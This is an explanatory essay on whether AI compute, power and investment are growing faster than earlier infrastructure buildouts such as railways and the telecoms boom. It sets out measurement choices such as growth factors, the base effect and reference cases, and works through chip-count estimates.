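# Whether AI Developers Are Accumulating Compute and Capital Faster Than Earlier Buildouts

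## The claim and the quantities behind it

The AI buildout is the growth, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, in the chips, data centers, electric power and money that companies put into artificial intelligence. Many writers call it unprecedented, usually meaning one of two things.

Some people who make this claim mean the buildout's size. The economics newsletter Apricitas wrote in February 2026 that AI was already one of the largest investments in American history as a share of the economy. The Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that spending through 2032 will be larger than every major American infrastructure boom from the canals onward. Others mean its speed. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones,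 solar power or genome sequencing had grown at their peaks.

Not everyone agrees. Bloomberg Opinion's *The AI Spending Boom Is Massive But Not Unprecedented*, from October 2025, put AI spending below that of the technology and telecoms boom of the late 1990s, and warned that different ways of counting give quite different results. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, described the AI boom only as "among the largest" technology-driven booms in US history.

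The dispute matters to people who forecast AI because computing power is a large part of what makes models better, and Epoch AI attributes a significant portion of recent improvement to it. Some forecasts therefore begin with chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year through 2027, then estimates how much of it could run AI research agents. Other forecasters reason from earlier technologies. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), points out that measured productivity gains from general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy ends up using, as with electricity, have historically lagged investment by years. Expecting the same lag for AI assumes that AI is similar to those technologies, and that assumption is weaker if AI developers are accumulating resources faster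 than any of the earlier buildouts did.

How much weaker is debatable. More chips do not by themselves make an insurance company reorganize its claims department, and Soto and colleagues report that firms' use of AI remains shallow even where many have adopted it. A record could also point toward a crash, because in the model behind *The AI investment race*, larger booms end in more disruptive busts. Spending is evidence of what firms expect as well as a cause of progress. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works backward from investment to the productivity boom that would justify it. It estimates between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030, a range that includes both a good decade and an economic revolution.

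### Four resources

AI companies are accumulating computing capacity, electric power, investment, revenue, and outside funding. These are distinct quantities, but they are linked closely enough that people often mistake them for one.

Computing capacity, or "compute", means the chips a company has running. People also use "compute" for the number of operations in one training run, which is what Epoch AI's fourfold figure measures. A developer can increase that number by training for longer, without buying any chips. Epoch AI found that training runs had been lengthening by about 20% a year since 2010, so growth in training compute somewhat overstates growth in hardware.

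Engineers rate data centers by the power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips it tracks would draw over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average consumption, before counting server and building overheads.

Van Nieuwerburgh's worked example converts power into chips and then into dollars. A 200 MW campus loses about a sixth of its power to cooling and other overheads, which leaves 167 MW for computing equipment. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power about 1,170 racks, or roughly 84,000 chips. The campus costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt, with two-thirds going to computing equipment and the rest to the building and its power supply. Analysts routinely use conversions like these because companies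 disclose one quantity and not the others.

The conversion rates between money, power and compute change, though, so a buildout can set a record when measured in chips but not in dollars. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest cloud companies raised their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) by only about 70% that year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

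More compute lets a developer train better models and serve more customers, whose payments help buy more compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in a January 2026 post, "Revenue funds the next leap." Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* quoted the post and interpreted it as an effort to reassure investors.

Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence of the loop than a blog post. In the first half of 2025 the company took in $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so investors were covering the difference. A year later revenue was $16.3 billion and compute cost $8.95 billion. The loop now seems to pay for itself, but Anthropic has ordered far more compute than it currently pays for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates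 that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice its annual revenue at the mid-2026 pace. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so today's revenue depends on compute it ordered when it was much smaller.

Adding the four resources together would count some dollars several times. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. A dollar from Google can therefore count as Anthropic's funding, then as Google's cloud revenue, and then as Google's capital expenditure on chips.

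### Who holds them

AI developers are the companies and divisions that train leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hyperscalers are the companies that build and own most of the data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the American hyperscalers. The industry as a whole includes both groups and everyone else with AI chips, such as smaller model makers and specialist cloud firms like CoreWeave.

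Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, so for them "accumulating" compute mostly means gaining the use of it. One reason they rent is credit. In a March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh observed that neither company had a public credit rating or could have supported financing on this scale alone, so in effect they rely on the hyperscalers' balance sheets as well as their chips.

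A record for hyperscaler spending is therefore not necessarily a record for developers. Much of what hyperscalers buy goes to other uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, and Meta needs many chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Hyperscaler spending is an imperfect guide even to the industry as a whole. Soto and colleagues note that it includes projects unrelated to AI and leaves out part of the cost of the data centers that hyperscalers lease.

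The inference also fails in the other direction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from its rival xAI. The deal gave Anthropic a great deal of compute without adding to the world's total. Developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of existing compute, but only until there is little left to take. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Within five years they hold about 80%, and from then on they can grow little faster than chip production does.

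Renting compute is also getting harder to distinguish from owning it. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic told investors it was moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and directly leased chips, with about $161 billion in equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom.

### Units

A stock is the amount that exists on a given date, such as the chips installed on December 31 or the miles of railway track in service. A flow is the amount added over a period, such as the chips sold in a quarter or the miles of track laid in a year. If chip sales stopped growing and held steady, the flow would be flat, but the stock would keep rising for years, by a smaller percentage each year. Comparing the stock of one technology with the flow of another is therefore misleading, and it is easy to do by accident.

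A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so 3× means that it triples. Doubling time expresses the same thing in months. A quantity with a constant growth factor *g* has multiplied by *g* to the power *t* after *t* years; setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The formula gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or about nine months. A growth factor of 4× means doubling every six months, and the hyperscalers' 70% annual increase in spending means doubling about every 16.

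Because chips differ so much, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, which is coarse but good enough for much AI work. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at that precision by the H100's, so a chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5. These speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance depends on the job. For some jobs, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, matters more. *Compute Forecast* switches to that measure when it estimates how many AI agents a company could run.

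Share of GDP is a year's spending divided by the value of everything the economy produced that year, so it allows comparison between buildouts in economies of different sizes. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026) puts the cost of the 19th-century American railroad network at about $173 billion in today's dollars, less than half of what five hyperscalers spent in 2025. But the US economy was smaller then, and the railroads accounted for more than 2% of its output for 20 years. The share also depends on which economy's GDP is used. Epoch AI estimated that AI capital expenditure of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP but only about 1% of the world's, and some of those data centers are outside the United States.

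### The earlier buildouts

The first buildout to compare is the canal boom of the 1830s, when American states and companies rushed to dig waterways that would carry freight inland. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists it among the investment manias that ended in a market correction.

Britain had a railway mania in the 1840s, and the United States built most of its railways in the decades after the Civil War, cutting the journey from the east coast to California from months to under four days. In *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, the historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) regards the American boom of the 1870s as the last time private capital was invested in a new infrastructure technology on a comparable scale.

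Van Nieuwerburgh dates American electrification, when utilities built power stations and ran lines to factories and homes, to 1905–1925. The interstate highways followed in 1956–1973, but governments paid for them, so they are weak evidence of what private investors will risk. The telecoms and fiber buildout of 1996–2003 is the most similar to the AI buildout, because private companies laid data cables ahead of demand. Much of that cable then sat unused.

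Housing and war are less obvious comparisons. In the 2000s Americans borrowed heavily to build and buy homes until prices collapsed between 2006 and 2009. The housing boom involved no new technology, but it shows how much capital can go into one kind of asset, and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses it to estimate the damage an AI crash might do. Wartime mobilization, especially in the Second World War, is the upper limit. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz ranks it far above every peacetime project, though a wartime government can ration steel and direct factories, powers that companies such as Microsoft lack.

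### What "already" rules out

Whether AI companies are *already* ahead of these cases depends only on the money spent, chips running, and revenue earned by late 2026. Much of the evidence in circulation also counts what is projected to happen later. Van Nieuwerburgh's headline figure, 3.6% of GDP a year, is an average over 2025–2032, and six of those eight years had yet to begin when he published it in September 2026. His March draft had put the figure at 2.8%, an example of how much such projections can change in six months. The Wall Street Journal's story, which Mint carried as *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history*, correctly treated the claim as a projection, saying AI was "on track" to become the biggest bet. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Economy*, summarizing that story, said AI was already the biggest.

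Contracts raise the same problem. Anthropic's plan to spend at least $518 billion over a decade is mostly binding, but much of the capacity it covers does not exist yet. Even a paid-for chip may be sitting in a warehouse. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

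## Choosing a measure and a fair set of earlier cases

People who agree on all the figures for chips and spending can still disagree about whether AI is outpacing the railways, because "outpacing" has at least five meanings. One buildout may reach a higher level than another, rise by more in total, increase its share of the economy by more percentage points each year, multiply by a larger factor each year, or add up to more over the whole period.

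These can give different answers. Suppose tramways, dams and robots each had a four-year boom, in different eras and economies of different sizes. The figures are invented and are in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars a year.

| | Size of economy | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramways | 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Dams | 5,000 | 90 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
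| Robots | 10,000 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

In the formulas below, x₀ is spending in the first year, xₙ is spending *n* years later, and Y is the size of the economy, held constant to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Meaning | Formula | Tramways | Dams | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | xₙ | 40 | 100 | 64 |
| Total rise | xₙ − x₀ | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Percentage points a year | 100 × (xₙ/Yₙ − x₀/Y₀) ÷ n | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
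| Growth factor | (xₙ ÷ x₀)^(1/n) | 1.19 | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| Cumulative total | x₀ + x₁ + … + xₙ | 150 | 475 | 124 |

Each industry here ranks first on at least one measure. Dams rank first on level and cumulative total, robots on total rise and growth factor, and tramways on percentage points. "Level" is also ambiguous, because as a share of the economy, tramways rank first, at 4%, and robots rank last, at 0.64%.

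The result also depends on the date of the comparison. If robot spending keeps doubling each year while dam spending holds at 100, robots overtake dams on level in year 5 but on cumulative total only in year 7. A claim that robots hold the cumulative record would therefore be wrong in year 6 and right in year 7, although the pace is the same in both years.

The right measure depends on its purpose. A grid operator has to supply the total rise in gigawatts, whatever the growth factor, while a central bank worried about a crash cares more about the share of the economy at risk. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, points out that levels, logarithms and growth rates each imply a different idea of speed.

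### The base effect

Growth factors make small things look fast. If one technology goes from 1 unit to 10 while another, in the same economy and period, goes from 1,000 to 3,000, the small one has grown tenfold and the large one only threefold. But the large one added 2,000 units against 9, ended up 300 times bigger, gained about 220 times as many percentage points as a share of the economy, and has a far larger cumulative total.

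The small technology might still matter more in the long run. If both kept up their rates, it would be ahead after six such periods, with 1,000,000 units against 729,000. In practice, growth factors usually fall long before that. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues cite two studies of this pattern in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (2012). Höök and colleagues found that the growth rates of energy sources such as coal, oil and nuclear power fell as their output rose. In Kramer and Haigh's description, new energy technologies grow about 26% a year for two decades, a hundredfold increase that still brings them to only about 1% of the world's energy supply. After that, they grow by a similar amount each year.

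One way to correct for the base effect is to report the absolute increase next to the growth factor, and another is to ignore growth below some minimum size. These corrections matter more for some AI figures than for others. Anthropic's half-year revenue rose fourteenfold between 2025 and 2026, but it started from $1.16 billion, so the base effect may explain much of that growth. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose by only 70% in 2025, but it was already enormous, so the base effect explains little of the increase.

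### Lining up booms from different eras

The AI boom is about four years old, and most of the earlier ones are over. To compare them fairly, an analyst has to choose which period of each to compare. The usual options are to match the booms by size, by age or by their fastest stretch.

Matching by size means measuring each technology's growth from the point when it reaches the same threshold. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, researchers describe their study of the 60 largest national electricity markets, which treats wind or solar power as having taken off once it supplies 1% of a country's electricity. Starting at a threshold removes most of the base effect, because growth from almost nothing isn't counted. It favors technologies that took a long time to reach the threshold and then accelerated, because the slow years aren't counted either.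 It also leaves out every technology that never reached the threshold. The threshold should normally be a share of something, because a gigawatt was a much larger part of the electricity system in 1920 than it is now.

Matching by age is easier to draw on a chart, but the result depends on which year counts as the start. The asset manager Vanguard uses this approach for AI and four earlier American-style investment cycles (railroads, postwar car manufacturing, telecoms, and oil and gas), plotting the change in each one's share of GDP against the years since it started. Wilson and colleagues' data on solar power begin in 1975, whereas Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, date its worldwide take-off to 2010. Solar's growth looks slow when counted from 1975 and very fast when counted from 2010. Similarly, counting AI's growth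 from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 skips years of slower growth, so it would be unfair to compare it with railway growth counted from the first experimental line. Jakhmola and colleagues choose the start date with a statistical method, rather than by eye, that looks for the year in which growth turned from erratic to consistent.

The last option compares each boom at its fastest. This is more favorable to old technologies, whose records include decades of slow building before and after the boom. But it also favors short bursts, and it can be unfair to a boom that is still going, which may not have reached its fastest years yet. The periods compared also have to be the same length, because a boom's fastest single year is always at least as fast as its fastest five-year average.

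### How energy researchers measure speed

Climate researchers have spent years on a very similar question: whether solar, wind and other clean technologies can grow as fast as plans to limit global warming require, and whether anything comparable ever has. They usually begin by fitting an S-shaped curve, on which growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology fills its market. The standard version is the logistic curve:

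y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, *b* is the curve's steepness, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the technology has reached half its ceiling and is adding the most each year. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost exponential, with a yearly growth factor of e^b.

Wilson and colleagues use this curve to get K, which measures how far the technology spread, and the time it took to go from 10% to 90% of K. The curve reaches 10% of K at ln 9 ÷ *b* years before the midpoint and 90% at ln 9 ÷ *b* years after it, so this time is 2 × ln 9 ÷ *b*, or about 4.4 ÷ *b*. They then divide K by total energy consumption at the midpoint, much as one divides spending by GDP.

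They did this for eight technologies, including oil refineries, nuclear power, American cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs. Larger expansions took longer, and the relationship was more regular than the researchers had expected. Each extra decade went with an expansion about 4.5 times as large relative to the energy system. A buildout can therefore usefully be called "fast" if it grows larger than expected for the time it takes. But eight cases are not many, and the method works poorly for AI. It counts all the capacity ever installed, which smooths out volatile years but would include many chips that companies had already retired. It also requires an estimate of the level at which growth will stop. Wilson and colleagues had to drop solar power from their historical cases because it was still growing exponentially or had too little data for a reliable fit, and AI would probably have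 to be dropped too.

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, instead measure the fastest yearly addition and divide it by the size of the market. The steepest slope of a logistic curve is *b* × K ÷ 4, so the peak growth rate is

G = (b × K ÷ 4) ÷ total electricity supply

For the typical country, this came to 0.8% of electricity supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. In half of the scenarios that hold warming to 1.5°C, the whole world exceeds 1.3% for wind and 1.4% for solar.

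Dividing by the market may not fully correct for the size of a country. The Breakthrough Institute article reports that wind peaked at 2.6% of supply a year in Ireland, while large countries rarely passed 1.5%. A few big wind farms make up a larger share of supply in Ireland than they would in a large country. A record set in a small territory is therefore a demanding standard for a national or worldwide boom.

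These two groups came to nearly opposite conclusions. Wilson and colleagues judged climate scenarios slow by historical standards, while Cherp and colleagues judged many of them faster than anything a large country had managed. They disagreed partly because they examined different scenarios, but they also measured different things. If solar power grows for a whole century, its expansion can look slow when timed from start to finish and still require very fast growth in its peak year. Researchers have had a similar dispute about nuclear power. Lovins, Palazzi and colleagues (2018) addressed it in *Relative deployment rates of renewable and nuclear power: A cautionary tale of two metrics*. According to Solar Builder's *RMI*, they were rebutting analyses that had ranked nuclear power as the faster technology, and they blamed that ranking on bad methodology.

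Fitting an S-curve does not carry over to AI, at least for now. Jakhmola and colleagues show that logistic curves describe finished expansions well but predict unfinished ones badly, with errors in either direction. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026) finds that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is visible. Dividing yearly additions by the size of the market is more useful, because it needs no ceiling. Analysts can divide new data-center power by total electricity capacity, or spending by GDP. Compute has no such obvious denominator, because dividing this year's AI chips by the AI chips that already exist only gives the growth factor again.

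### Choosing the earlier cases

*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of earlier cases matters. Green hydrogen is made from water with renewable electricity. In 2021 the world had too few of the machines that make it for their own history to be much of a guide, so the researchers used growth rates from other technologies, which they separated into two groups.

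The cases for ordinary growth were wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, when both were growing fastest, measured over seven-year periods. Their growth averaged 39% a year worldwide and 50% in the European Union. The cases for growth under emergency or otherwise unusual conditions included American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail, internet hosts and smartphones. Their growth averaged 126% a year, but only American wartime production exceeded 100%, so the war accounts for much of the difference from ordinary growth.

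They then estimated the chance that the European Union would meet its 2030 hydrogen target. Using the same machines, target and starting point, they got 0.2% with ordinary growth and 49% with growth like that in the unusual cases. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, since the researchers fitted different curves to them and included a couple of yearly flows among the stocks, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this wide. They were right to keep the groups separate, because wartime rates are a poor guide to how fast private companies normally build.

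A writer can make AI look unprecedented without saying anything false by leaving out fast earlier cases. The hydrogen researchers wrote in Carbon Brief that doubling every year was unprecedented *for energy technologies*, which is consistent with American aircraft factories having done it in the 1940s. Readers can check how a claim qualifies "unprecedented" and whether it leaves out an obvious fast case, such as smartphones or wartime production.

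Comparing AI only with famous booms tends to make it look more ordinary, and more likely to end badly, than comparing it with typical technologies would. This is because people remember booms like the railways and the telecoms bubble for their size or their bad endings. A short list of well-known cases with no rule for inclusion is a sign of this bias. It is better to assemble the cases before making the comparison, as Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) did in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* with 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones.

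Even a list that long has gaps. According to Wagenvoort's thesis, the collection kept only technologies with a complete S-curve, so it is a sample of successes and gives little evidence of how often a fast start fails to last. The cleaning also removed outliers by hand, and Odenweller and colleagues excluded Covid vaccinations because they spread so much faster than everything else. Removing outliers is sensible when predicting how an ordinary technology will spread, but it is a bad idea when testing a claim about records, because the outlier may be the record.

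The mistake of comparing one boom's peak with another's long average is harder to notice. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, gives the capital expenditure of publicly traded American telecoms companies as $47 billion in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002. That is growth of about 21% a year from 1995 to 2000, but less than 1% a year from 1995 to 2002. AI's growth in its best year easily exceeds the second figure. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026), by Jakhmola and colleagues, finds a milder slowdown in wind and solar power, which settle after their first peak into a "cruising speed" of about 0.7 percentage points of electricity generation a year. Readers can check the dates on both sides for warning signs, such as a single year set against a range like "1870–1890",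 or a range that runs well past a crash.

Comparing a forecast for AI, such as Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 2025–2032, with actual figures for an earlier buildout can also mislead. Forecasts often rely on announcements, and Odenweller and colleagues found that 80% of the additional hydrogen capacity announced for completion by 2023 did not yet have a final investment decision. The railway figures include only railways that were built. A figure is at least partly a forecast if its period ends after the publication date. Vanguard's chart makes the distinction visible, with a dashed line for its December 2025 forecast and a solid line for the actual figures.

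Marciniak also warns that mixing different kinds of investment can make AI look more exceptional than it is. Venture capital, corporate capital expenditure, public research funding and a country's total fixed investment all count different things.

### What a claim has to state

"AI is growing faster than any technology in history" is impossible to check. A version that someone could check is: "Between 2023 and 2025, the worldwide capital expenditure of the five largest hyperscalers rose by more percentage points of US GDP than American telecoms companies' capital expenditure did between 1998 and 2000." It may be true or false, but it answers six questions that the first version leaves open:

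- Which resource is growing: compute, power, investment, revenue or outside funding? Is the figure a stock or a flow?
- Who holds it: one developer, the hyperscalers or the whole industry?
- Which territory does it cover, and whose economy or electricity supply is the denominator?
- When does the period start and end, and has all of it already happened?
- Which of the five meanings of "outpacing" applies?
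- What are the reference cases, how did the writer choose them, and do they line up by size, by age or by fastest stretch?

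## Measuring how fast AI compute and power are growing

Chipmakers rarely disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell, and few data-center owners say how many they run. Most public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, based on chipmakers' financial accounts, developers' disclosures about their power and spending, and satellite images of data centers. Its estimates of growth range from about 2.5× a year for chips sold worldwide to about 4× a year for the compute OpenAI uses.

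### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia's accounts matter most because its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. Every quarter the company reports its revenue from "compute", which is mostly chips and servers for data centers. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about which products are selling, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

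Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion between February 2024 and January 2025. The H100 and its close relative the H200 accounted for roughly 80% of that, or $82 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price per chip in 2024 is about $28,200. Dividing the $82 billion by that price gives a simplified estimate of 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI calculates quarter by quarter and gets about 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

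Price is the least reliable input. Reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover the chip alone and others include a share of the server around it. Epoch AI narrows this to $25,000–$32,000 for 2024, but the count in the example is still 3.3 million chips at the low price and 2.6 million at the high one. Epoch AI also once found a bug in its code that had set prices for 2024 and 2025 too high, which made the chip counts too low.

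Outsiders have had one good chance to check these numbers against Nvidia's own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Counting each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s, the model's estimate of total computing power was about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures. Its Blackwell estimate was 15% below his, and Epoch AI has several possible explanations but hasn't settled on one.

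The evidence on other chipmakers is thinner. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on analysts' counts for Huawei and mainly on one company disclosure for Amazon. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. The upper end of most of its 90% ranges is about twice the lower end.

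The last step is to multiply each count by the chip's peak speed relative to an H100 and add up the results. The A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as 0.32 of an H100, and Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China under American export rules, counts as only 0.15, yet it sold for about $12,000, nearly half the price of an H100. The price may partly reflect Chinese buyers' lack of alternatives, but it also suggests that the H20 was more useful than its peak speed implies. Epoch AI notes that chips also differ in memory and software, and that the conversion is most accurate for training models.

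Many of these errors affect growth estimates less than totals. If the estimated prices are 20% too high in every year, all the counts are too low by the same proportion and the growth factor doesn't change. But errors that affect only some years can distort growth, as when undercounting Blackwell chips makes 2025's growth look slower than it was because very few existed in 2024.

### How fast the world total is growing

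The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The most recent sales estimate, from Epoch AI in October 2026, is that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and H100s accounted for most of it. In Epoch AI's dataset as of January 2026, chipmakers sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023.

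The stock of chips has been growing faster than sales because, after sales jumped sixfold, there were few chips from earlier years compared with each new year's purchases. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to 2.5× a year as well.

Many people still quote an older Epoch AI figure that global AI compute capacity grows 3.3× a year, doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1× for that growth rate.

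The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the older estimate fits a single trend to quarterly sales since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. One year of 6× growth followed by two years of 2.5× growth multiplies sales by 37.5, which is equivalent to about 3.3× per year.

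Starting in 2022 is also a problem because Epoch AI's sales data cover Nvidia from 2022 but AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. Those three companies add about 232,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024, or 25% of the total for that period, although they had sold AI chips before then. Their addition to the data can look like growth in a trend that spans that date. The 2.5× figure is therefore a better measure of the current pace. It is also only slightly above an older Epoch AI estimate that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3× a year since 2019.

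Nvidia's compute revenue is a rough check on estimates of compute growth. It rose 3.4-fold in the year to January 2024 and 2.6-fold the following year. Over the next three quarters, to October 2025, it averaged $37 billion a quarter, only about 45% above the previous year's average. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the world added 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024.

Better chips can explain most of that gap. Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100 and costs about 1.5 times as much at Epoch AI's central prices for 2025. Each dollar therefore buys about 1.7 times as much compute, and 1.45 × 1.7 is about 2.5. This shows that a large part of 2025's growth came from customers switching to a new generation of chips, which they can do only once per generation. The calculation can't reveal an error in the prices, because the chip counts depend on the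 same prices.

Growth may have slowed further in 2026. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. But Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half of what all chipmakers sold in the last quarter of 2025.

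### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI estimates the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
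| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centers in Memphis. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between these labs and their other businesses. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

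To convert these figures into compute, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year held the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier, to allow time for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of server and networking equipment, so a megawatt can run about 690 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's compute per gigawatt therefore rises as Blackwell chips make up more of its fleet.

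| OpenAI | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (GW) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.1× |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.1× |
| Compute per GW | 515,000 | 643,000 | 917,000 | 1.3× |

The last row is compute divided by power, so its growth factor is 4.1 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3. OpenAI tripled its power each year, and better chips gave it about a third more compute from each gigawatt. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add instead of multiplying, about 80% of the growth came from more power and 20% from better chips. Better chips contributed more in 2025 (1.43×) than in 2024 (1.25×) because Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers in 2025.

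This split is only as reliable as the assumption about OpenAI's chips, since the compute figures were derived from the power figures. Rounding adds further uncertainty. If "0.2 GW" could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and 1.9 GW is equally imprecise, power grew between 2.7× and 3.6× a year. The power figures may also cover the whole site, including cooling, though Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment. If they do cover the whole site, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be just over 1 million H100-equivalents, but the growth in power would be unchanged as long as OpenAI used the same definition throughout.

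Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, much higher than the first estimate, and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the first. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2× in 2025 by this method, compared with 4.5× by the first, which is based on power. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because it needs fewer assumptions, but the difference is a reason to treat 4× as approximate.

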